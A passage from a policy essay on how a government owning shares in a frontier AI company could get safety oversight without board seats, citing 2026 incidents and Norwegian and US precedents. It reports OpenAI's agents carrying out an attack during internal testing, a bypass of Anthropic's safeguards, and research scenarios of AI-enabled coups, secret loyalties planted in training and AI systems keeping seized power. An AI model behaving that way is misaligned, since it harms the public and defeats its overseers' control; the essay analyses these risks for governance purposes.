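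The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that it had received no specific details in writing. According to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), it also argued that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could do what the researchers had made Fable do. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

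The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. In a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that it no longer needed a licence. Anthropic also promised the government:

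- early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security
- staff to work beside government testers
- prompt notice of serious ways around its safeguards
- a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A government director making the same request would probably have had no more success, whereas the government's order took effect at once.

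A request was enough to get OpenAI to limit a release. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked the company to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI complied the next day. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer.

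With an order in force against a competitor, the request must have been hard to refuse. The order may not have been the only reason OpenAI agreed, since Axios's source said the company had been working with the administration on the launch since before it was issued. OpenAI objected to the arrangement in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), arguing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. A few days later, news broke that OpenAI had offered the government a five percent stake. According to Avcioglu (2026), Sam Altman had first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, so the offer was more than a reaction to the events of June.

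These powers covered releases but not what a company does with its models in its own laboratories, where the July attack began. The models involved included the unreleased prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose abilities OpenAI had shown the government in June. The review of Sol before its launch did not extend to how OpenAI tested it afterwards. A government that follows Norway's practice and relies on its powers as a regulator would therefore know least about training and internal testing, and other arrangements would have to fill that gap.

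### What could fill the gap

A state could combine several substitutes for a board seat.

| Substitute | What it gives the state | Main cost | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | An independent account of what a model can do, or of what went wrong | Fees, staff time and computing power | Nobody, unless a contract or law guarantees access |
| Contract terms | Test results, early warnings and access for government testers | Worse financial terms for the state | The government, in court or by withholding money |
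| Reserved matters | Notice of named decisions, or a say in them | Delay, and responsibility for what the state approves | Shareholders with enough votes, or a court |
| Golden share | A veto that other shareholders cannot outvote | A lower value for everyone's shares, and blame for how the state uses the veto | The holder, in court |
| Licensing | Control over named activities at every company | Expert staff, delay and less access for users | A government agency, with legal penalties |

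### Outside evaluators

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents behaved. They published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That left out the week after the attack, when OpenAI had not yet realised that its agents were responsible. An owner judging the managers would most want to know about that week.

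A company that hires its own evaluators can limit what they examine. The state could avoid this by choosing the evaluators itself and writing the scope of their work into its investment agreement, along with a right to question staff. The state would have to pay them, and the company would have to give them computing power and access to unannounced models. Good evaluators are scarce, and many have worked for the companies they would examine.

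Governments also have their own evaluators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable's safeguards before and after the June repair. Anthropic reported that the Center's researchers found both versions "extraordinarily strong". A company is more likely to publish praise than criticism, so the government should keep the right to publish the findings itself.

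### Contract terms

Anthropic's June promises would make a good first draft of a contract. As statements on a company's website, they are hard to enforce, and Anthropic can withdraw them. An investment agreement could set deadlines for the same promises. The state could also pay for its shares in instalments and withhold the next one if the company broke a promise, which would be much faster than suing.

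A contract can also cover a company's internal work. OpenAI's monitoring system already generates highest-priority alerts for the company's staff. The contract could require the company to send the government a short notice of each such alert within a day and a fuller account within a week. This would add little work for the company. The government would need someone on duty who could understand the notice, which an ownership department that meets its companies every quarter is unlikely to have.

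Companies may refuse terms they dislike. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk". A government has less bargaining power to get safety terms if it also needs the company's products.

### Reserved matters for an AI company

Petoro's is not the only Norwegian board that a statute restricts, because the law also limits what the boards of the regional health authorities may decide alone. Norway's financial regulations also require the state to fit its control of each company to the size of its holding, the company's character and its risks. A list of reserved matters for an AI company would therefore fit within the Norwegian approach, though it would be unusual for a company that competes with others. The list might require the board to give the ministry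 written notice, with a waiting period, before the company:

- starts a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- begins using or releases a model if it cannot rule out that the model has reached the highest danger level
- resumes work that it stopped for safety reasons
- lets another organisation hold a copy of the weights of its most advanced models
- changes the safety rules that define the danger levels

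The effect of the second item depends heavily on which event triggers it. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and released the model 27 days later. A clause triggered by that statement would have allowed a 14-day wait without delaying the release. If only the formal rating on 1 September had triggered the clause, the same wait would have delayed the release by 12 days.

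Without the last item, a company could make the clause ineffective by redefining its terms. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching levels the document had treated as distant. The new version may well be better, but an owner whose rights depend on the word "Critical" needs to know before its meaning changes.

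The list should leave the board free to pause, withdraw a model or lock away its weights without telling the ministry first, so that nothing on it slows the company down when it wants to stop. The list should also state what happens if the ministry does not answer. If the company may then go ahead, the ministry's silence should not count as approval, because the state could otherwise share responsibility for a decision it never considered.

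A right of consent gives the state more control than a right to notice, but it also makes the state more answerable for what the company does. A minister who approved a model that later caused a disaster would be about as answerable as one who had ordered its release. Notice with a waiting period is enough when the state can act during the wait, for instance by using its regulatory powers.

If the board ignores the list, the company may be able to claim damages from the directors, and a court might stop a planned release if the state asked in time.

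### A golden share

The US government obtained a golden share in the steelmaker U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. U.S. Steel now needs the president's consent for steps such as moving its headquarters abroad. Directors can easily recognise such a decision, and it takes months to carry out. An AI company's equivalent might be moving its model weights to another country.

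The government would use its share better with a veto only over dropping the safety rules or dissolving the body that enforces them. Such decisions would come up rarely and give it time to think. A veto over every release would require a technical judgement every few weeks, and people could say the government had agreed to any release it didn't block.

The golden share might also cause trouble abroad. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that other countries could demand their own stakes before letting American AI companies into their markets, the Hindustan Times reported. He was discussing ordinary shares. A veto would give foreign governments a stronger reason to worry, because their hospitals and ministries could find that another country controlled a service they relied on, as had already happened in June without a golden share.

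### Licensing

Under licensing, a company needs a permit from a public body to do certain things. The export controls on Fable worked this way for 18 days, and they show the drawbacks of a blunt licence. The order covered foreigners, and because the company could not tell which users were foreign, hundreds of millions of people lost the product. The repaired filter also blocks more harmless requests than the old one. A company that learned to verify nationality could keep its model running for Americans next time, so the same order might have less effect than it did in June.

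A licensing law written for AI could cover training and internal use as well as release. It would need published criteria, a way to appeal and an agency with enough experts to answer quickly. After its quarrel with the government, Anthropic still argued for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all developers. OpenAI also wanted a repeatable process to replace case-by-case requests. Both companies would gain from knowing what to expect, and may have hoped the rules would be lighter than the orders.

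Licensing would also let an agency apply the same condition to every frontier AI company. If a government instead owned part of OpenAI and persuaded the company to pause, competitors in which the government held no shares could keep training. In the United States, licensing would probably take an act of Congress, because the June testing order is voluntary and export controls are aimed at foreign access.

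## What keeping officials off the board protects against

A government that stays off a frontier AI company's board hears about many decisions late and can seldom act in time, but it gains several protections in return. Norway's government says its ownership model keeps public decisions impartial, limits what the state can lose and gives other investors confidence. Supporters often add that it keeps short-term politics out of business. With AI, the model may also help prevent a government from gaining direct command of very powerful systems by having its own people run a frontier company.

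### A regulator judging a company it helps to run

Because Norway keeps officials off company boards, a ministry does not have to judge plans that its own staff approved as directors, but much of the conflict of interest can remain. At Equinor, for example, the oil and energy ministry voted the state's 67 percent of the shares until a few years ago, while also handling many of the oil and gas industry's cases and complaints.

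EnergyWatch's *Norwegian state relegates Equinor ownership* reported that a majority of parliament's control committee had asked the government to consider moving the state's Equinor shares to another ministry. Freddy André Øvstegård, a member of the committee, criticised an "unfortunate mixture of roles". The government agreed and moved the shares to the trade ministry.

After the move, the officials who voted Equinor's shares no longer worked for the minister who ruled on its applications. This reduced the conflict of interest but did not end it, because the two ministers sat in the same cabinet and the state still received two thirds of every dividend. The committee's request also suggests that the exclusion rule was not enough by itself, even after Norway had applied it for about half a century.

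American history suggests that owning shares can bias a regulator no matter who sits on the board. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, US states often held shares in local banks, railways and canals. *Governance Challenges of Listed State-Owned Enterprises Around the World* (Milhaupt and Pargendler, 2017) cites several studies that found these states reluctant to license new companies in industries where they already owned shares, because competition could reduce their income. The states routinely appointed directors but generally left management to private managers. Banning officials from boards would probably not have helped the companies that were refused a licence.

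A government with shares in one AI company and none in its rivals would face the same temptation to favour that company whenever it decided which models could go on sale. In the United States, the Commerce Department could end up in the Norwegian oil ministry's old position. It negotiated the government's stake in Intel, runs the centre that tests frontier models and administers the kind of export controls that took Anthropic's Fable offline in June. Having a different department hold any AI shares would take little effort, and would probably do more for fairness than keeping officials off the board.

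A government can go further and give up its votes. During the 2008 financial crisis, US authorities acquired nearly 80 percent of the voting stock of the insurer AIG and transferred it to a trust with three trustees. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks, stated in the trust agreement that it did not intend to vote the shares, to avoid a conflict with its supervisory and monetary policy work. The authorities also doubted that the federal government could legally hold the shares without Congress's permission, so this is an imperfect example of a regulator acting on principle.

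### Does separating roles work elsewhere?

Norway separates the state's roles further in its oil industry, where a state company does business, a ministry sets policy, and a regulator supervises and gives technical advice. *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) compared ten countries that run their oil industries in very different ways, to see whether others should copy this separation.

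They concluded that a country can develop its oil successfully without separating these roles. Separation had worked where government bodies were capable and political competition was strong. Leaders without serious rivals often managed well with a single body that did everything, although that arrangement might not survive a change in politics. Countries with few skilled officials could do better by keeping the roles together until they had more. In an earlier version that covered eight countries, *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, they gave Nigeria as an example of the hardest case, because its politics were too competitive for one body to control the industry and its institutions were too weak for separation to work.

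Ten countries are too few to isolate the effect of separating roles from the other differences between them. The study compared ways of administering oil, so it can't show what difference officials on a company's board would make. Oil production is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, and the earlier version of the study expressly left human welfare aside.

The point about scarce staff does apply to AI. Even a rich democracy with an excellent civil service may employ very few people who can judge a frontier model's test results. If it divided them evenly between an ownership department and a regulator, both might be too weak. It would do better to give the regulator nearly all of them, since an owner that stays out of technical decisions needs them less.

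Norway's record also depended a good deal on circumstances. *Norway's Evolving Champion*, a study of Statoil by Thurber and Benedicte Tangen Istad, attributes the country's success in oil to much more than its formula for dividing roles. PESD, the Stanford University energy programme that published the study, described the reality as "messy and political" and said the system of government could restrain Statoil at a few key moments.

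### The state becoming liable for the board's decisions

The state's liability is normally limited to its investment, so the companies it owns can go bankrupt, as the Norwegian Government accepts. An official on the board could weaken this limit. In many countries an employer is liable for harm its staff carelessly cause at work, so the victims of a bad board decision could argue that the official was acting as the ministry's employee. With no official on the board, they would have to show that the state took part in some other way, such as by instructing the board or pressuring a director.

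The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show how far that protection goes when the losses are very large. They had private shareholders and the public task of making home loans easier to get. Under their charters, the US government did not guarantee their debts. The president could appoint five of the 18 directors at each company, but George W. Bush stopped doing so in 2004, and private shareholders then elected each whole board.

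In 2008, after about four years without new presidential appointees, the government took control of both companies and backed their debts. Investors had always expected this, whatever the charters said, and had therefore lent to the companies at lower interest rates than to comparable private firms.

An AI company with the state among its owners might get the same treatment from lenders. If one of its models disabled a country's hospitals, the public would probably also expect the government to pay the victims. A court might find that the state owed nothing because no official had taken part in the company's decision, but ministers would still face heavy pressure to pay. Keeping officials off the board therefore protects the state against some lawsuits, but much less against the cost of a disaster. The government could reduce that cost by requiring the company to set money aside or, if anyone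 would insure such a risk, to carry insurance.

### Co-investors fearing favours to the state

Any controlling shareholder may try to take more than a fair share of a company's profits. Milhaupt and Pargendler explain that a state also has stronger reasons than a private owner to pursue goals other than profit, such as lower prices, more jobs or contracts for its political allies. Some of these benefit the public and some don't, but the other shareholders help pay for all of them. Officials on the board would be well placed to ask for such favours, so keeping them off it should reassure investors.

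Investors and managers have sometimes distrusted government directors so much that the seats became useless. The US government owned 20 percent of the Second Bank of the United States, chartered in 1816, and appointed five of its 25 directors. The bank reportedly hid information from them because it feared a conflict of interest. Government directors at the Union Pacific Railroad, chartered in 1862, reported that the other directors kept them out of meetings. An AI company's managers could similarly settle sensitive matters before an official joined the meeting.

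Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, planned the First Bank of the United States so that the government stayed out of its management, because he feared that officials would abuse such power. The government bought 20 percent of the bank, and its main right was to inspect the bank's operations. A government could ask for much the same right today to learn about an AI company's safety tests, and private investors would have less reason to object to an inspector than to a director.

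Staying off the board does not stop a state from favouring itself by other means. In 2012, while the US government controlled Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Treasury changed its contract with them so that essentially all their future profits went to the government. Critics called this an unlawful seizure of the private shareholders' property. Careful investors in an AI company would therefore look at the state's contracts and the legal protection for minority shareholders as well as the list of directors.

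### What state ownership did to returns

Investors would also want to know whether companies with a Norwegian-style owner earn as much as private ones. *The Performance Differential between Private and State Owned Enterprises* (Goldeng, Grünfeld and Benito, 2008) compares state-owned and private companies using accounts that in principle covered every registered Norwegian company in the 1990s. Their 2004 working paper, *The Inferior Performance of State Owned Enterprises*, describes the method in detail. They measured return on assets, which is operating profit as a percentage of everything a firm owns. They counted a firm as state-owned if a public authority was its majority owner, and left out firms with fewer than ten employees.

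The comparison adjusted for the firm's industry, size, age and location, and for how much competition it faced. It used three groups of firms because many private firms never compete with a state firm. Each observation is one firm in one year.

| Industries included | Observations | State-owned | How far state firms' return on assets fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those where state and private firms each made up at least 10% of firms | 2,306 | 650 | 9.1–10.5 percentage points |
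| Those with at least one state firm and two private ones | 21,469 | 1,139 | 8.9–10.6 percentage points |
| All industries in the data | 74,583 | 2,849 | 8.3–8.6 percentage points |

The average return in the strictest group was 14.8 percent. The working paper concluded that state firms earned only a third of what private firms did, but that figure comes from subtracting the gap from the average for all firms. State firms made up 28 percent of the observations and pulled that average down. A gap of ten percentage points implies returns of about 17.6 percent for private firms and 7.6 percent for state firms, so state firms earned a little over two fifths of what private firms did. That is still a large difference, and it hardly changes between the three groups.

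In the published article, Goldeng and colleagues again found that private firms did significantly better overall. They found only weak evidence that managers of state firms learn from private competitors.

The exclusion rule was in force throughout the 1990s, so these results count against the claim that it alone makes state companies perform like private ones. They don't show that the rule is useless, because the data didn't cover who sat on the boards, and returns might have been even lower with officials there. The sample also left out oil, electricity, finance and companies that belonged to groups, which make up most of the value of the state's portfolio today, and the data predate Norway's regular white papers on ownership. Even in the strictest group, all the factors together explained only about a tenth of the differences in returns.

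A later study of listed Norwegian firms, *The benefits of internationalization for state-owned enterprises*, found no indication that state ownership reduces what companies gain from expanding abroad. This finding addresses a much narrower question, but it suggests that the gap of the 1990s may not apply to large listed companies.

Neither study would help much in judging a state stake in a frontier AI company. Such a company spends heavily on computing power long before it earns the money back, so its return on assets could be poor for years under any owner. A company could also earn a high return while exposing the public to serious danger.

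### Ministers using the company for short-term politics

A minister facing an election may want a company to do something popular that will cost it money later. A Norwegian minister could order this only through a formal shareholders' resolution, whereas an official on the board could raise it quietly at the next board meeting.

Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, shows how much damage such politics can do. According to Milhaupt and Pargendler, the government held the company's prices well below world levels to fight inflation. This caused large losses and left Petrobras with less to invest. The ruling Workers' Party and its coalition partners also appointed many of the company's most important executives, and some of those executives rigged bids to raise money for the party's campaigns. Petrobras had written off more than $2 billion in corrupt payments by 2016.

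Norway's rules would have made some difference, because they would have barred Brazil's finance minister, Guido Mantega, from chairing the Petrobras board. He did so for several years, including much of the period of price controls. But the government could fill senior management with its own people, so it did not need him on the board. Private investors and a good reputation did not prevent the abuse either. Petrobras shares traded in New York, and as late as 2014 the World Bank counted the company among the world's successful listed state enterprises.

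A government that needs cash can also favour the short term. The French agency that votes the state's shares is supposed to take a long view of industry, but the country's audit court criticised it for drawing dividends above the market rate, which the court feared would come at the expense of long-term investment. In partly owned companies, Norway's rule that shareholders can't raise the dividend guards against this better than keeping officials off the board does.

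The Norwegian system grew out of a political compromise about this danger. *Explaining State Ownership in Listed Companies in Norway* (2023) describes a compromise based on both trust and distrust, in which the parties trusted the state to behave like a passive private owner but distrusted it as an active industrialist. A government that bought AI shares to steer the company would be seeking the role that the Norwegian parties distrusted.

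With AI, a minister might be tempted to influence what the product tells people, for example by having a chatbot used by millions of voters describe the government's record favorably before an election. No minister would propose that as a resolution at a shareholders' meeting, but a friendly director could suggest it privately to the chief executive, even if that director were not an official.

### Loyal directors and private pressure

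A majority owner elects the directors, so it can choose loyal ones, and it can call them once they are on the board. If ministers can do both, keeping officials off the board may give very little protection.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac offer some support for this view. In 2003, when presidents still appointed some of the directors, the *Washington Post* ran an article headlined "Presidential Pals Populate Fannie, Freddie Boards". A rule against serving officials would not stop a president from appointing friends, who may be even more obliging than officials. A career civil servant has a secure job and can cite professional rules when refusing a request. A friend who enjoys a director's fee and status has good reason to please whoever can renew the appointment.

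Defenders of the Norwegian model can reply that votes at the shareholders' meeting leave a public record. A minister who replaced a competent board with political friends would have to do so in front of the other shareholders, the press and parliament. An official's comments and votes at a board meeting would normally stay confidential.

The public record of the state's votes is a useful but incomplete safeguard. It shows whom the state elected, but not what the minister said to them before or afterwards, since the owner dialogue is confidential. It also deters ministers only if somebody can punish them for what it shows. Thurber and his colleagues found that separating roles worked where political competition was strong, and public votes probably depend on the same condition.

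The Norwegian boards that got around the state's limit on bonuses show that directors do not always obey the owner who elected them. But this is weak evidence of independence, because the state did not threaten to replace anyone and the managers' income was at stake. A board might yield much sooner on something its managers cared less about.

A state can also limit its own choice of directors. When the US government took a controlling stake in General Motors during the financial crisis, it appointed ten of the twelve directors. By mid-2009 all of its appointees had to be independent, and they took over nominating new directors, while the government kept the right to vote against or remove directors. At Citigroup, where the government held about 34 percent, it promised to vote in proportion to the other shareholders on routine matters but kept a free vote on directors and major deals. The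 General Motors arrangement is the better model for limiting a state's choice of directors, because the Citigroup promise didn't cover that choice.

A government buying into an AI company could promise more, for instance to remove directors only for reasons it published. Investors would probably welcome that, but it would make it harder for the government to replace a board that was careless about safety. Replacing the board is one of the few strong powers an owner without a seat has.

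Milhaupt and Pargendler compared eight countries and concluded that there is no set "roadmap" for governing state-owned companies well, and that people may not even agree on what success means. They worked from national histories and legal rules, so they could not measure the effect of a single rule such as barring officials from boards. They chose Norway and Singapore partly because both are highly regarded for how they govern state companies. Both countries also have strong institutions, which a government buying shares in an AI company could not acquire by adopting the rule.

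### A government gaining direct command of powerful AI

Some researchers think that advanced AI could be very useful to a minister who wants to seize power. An aluminium company or a bank would be of little use for that, and Norway did not write its rule to prevent a coup.

Coups have always needed many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI able to do their work would let a very small group seize power without them. It describes three main dangers: developers could build systems that are loyal to one leader, someone could hide a secret loyalty in a system during training, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable models. The people seizing power could be politicians or the heads of an AI company.

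*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies similar reasoning to police forces, intelligence services and armies. A government that depends on security forces recruited from its own people can't treat those people too badly, and members of those forces may refuse an order. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both limits. They could also help a government predict protests and shut them down before they had any effect.

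Keeping officials off an AI company's board would give some protection against this. The chief executive can refuse to let the government use the models for repression. If ministry staff held most of the board seats, the government could replace the chief executive at a board meeting, and outsiders might learn of it only afterwards. If officials were barred and the directors stood by the chief executive, ministers would first have to replace the board at a shareholders' meeting. A listed Norwegian company must give three weeks' notice of such a meeting. That delay would hinder a state trying to stop a dangerous release, but here it would give employees, journalists, courts and members of parliament time to react.

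The protection has limits. A government with a majority would get its way after those three weeks unless somebody stopped it. It could also obtain the models without owning any shares, by buying access or passing a law. The Pentagon owned no part of Anthropic but still punished it for refusing to help with surveillance and autonomous warfare. If a government already had a copy of a model on its own computers, the company's board could do little about how officials used it.

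The problem would be worse if the state owned part of every company. Senator Sanders's bill would put every large American AI company under the influence of a single commission. The bill's limits on a president's power over that commission would matter far more than whether it elected civil servants as directors.

Keeping officials off the board makes it harder for a government to misuse the company, but slightly easier for the company's own leaders to do so unnoticed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use their own models before release, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next system. Without proper oversight, they could begin using it to gather power for themselves. A government director might notice this, though probably only if someone told the board who had access.

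Which danger is greater depends on who is in government and who runs the company. Both can change while the state owns the shares, and a single election can change the government. A parliament asked to approve the purchase should therefore judge the arrangement by what a minister it distrusted could do with it.

In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that human plotters would also make it easier for AI systems to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the systems to carry out the coup, and could not easily use other people to control the systems. If that is right, a leader would have a selfish reason not to attempt a coup, because the systems might keep the power they won. But this would not deter a leader who believed the systems were obedient.

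All of this rests on scenarios and reasoning from past coups. The studies of oil ministries, Norwegian firms and listed state companies can't test it, because none of the companies they cover sold anything that could replace soldiers or ministry staff.

A government's purchase agreement could still state that its shares carry no right to use the company's models or copy their weights. Any use by the government would then need a separate contract, which a parliamentary committee could read. To guard against insiders, the agreement could also require outside evaluators to check regularly who has unrestricted access to the newest model and to report to the board and the regulator.
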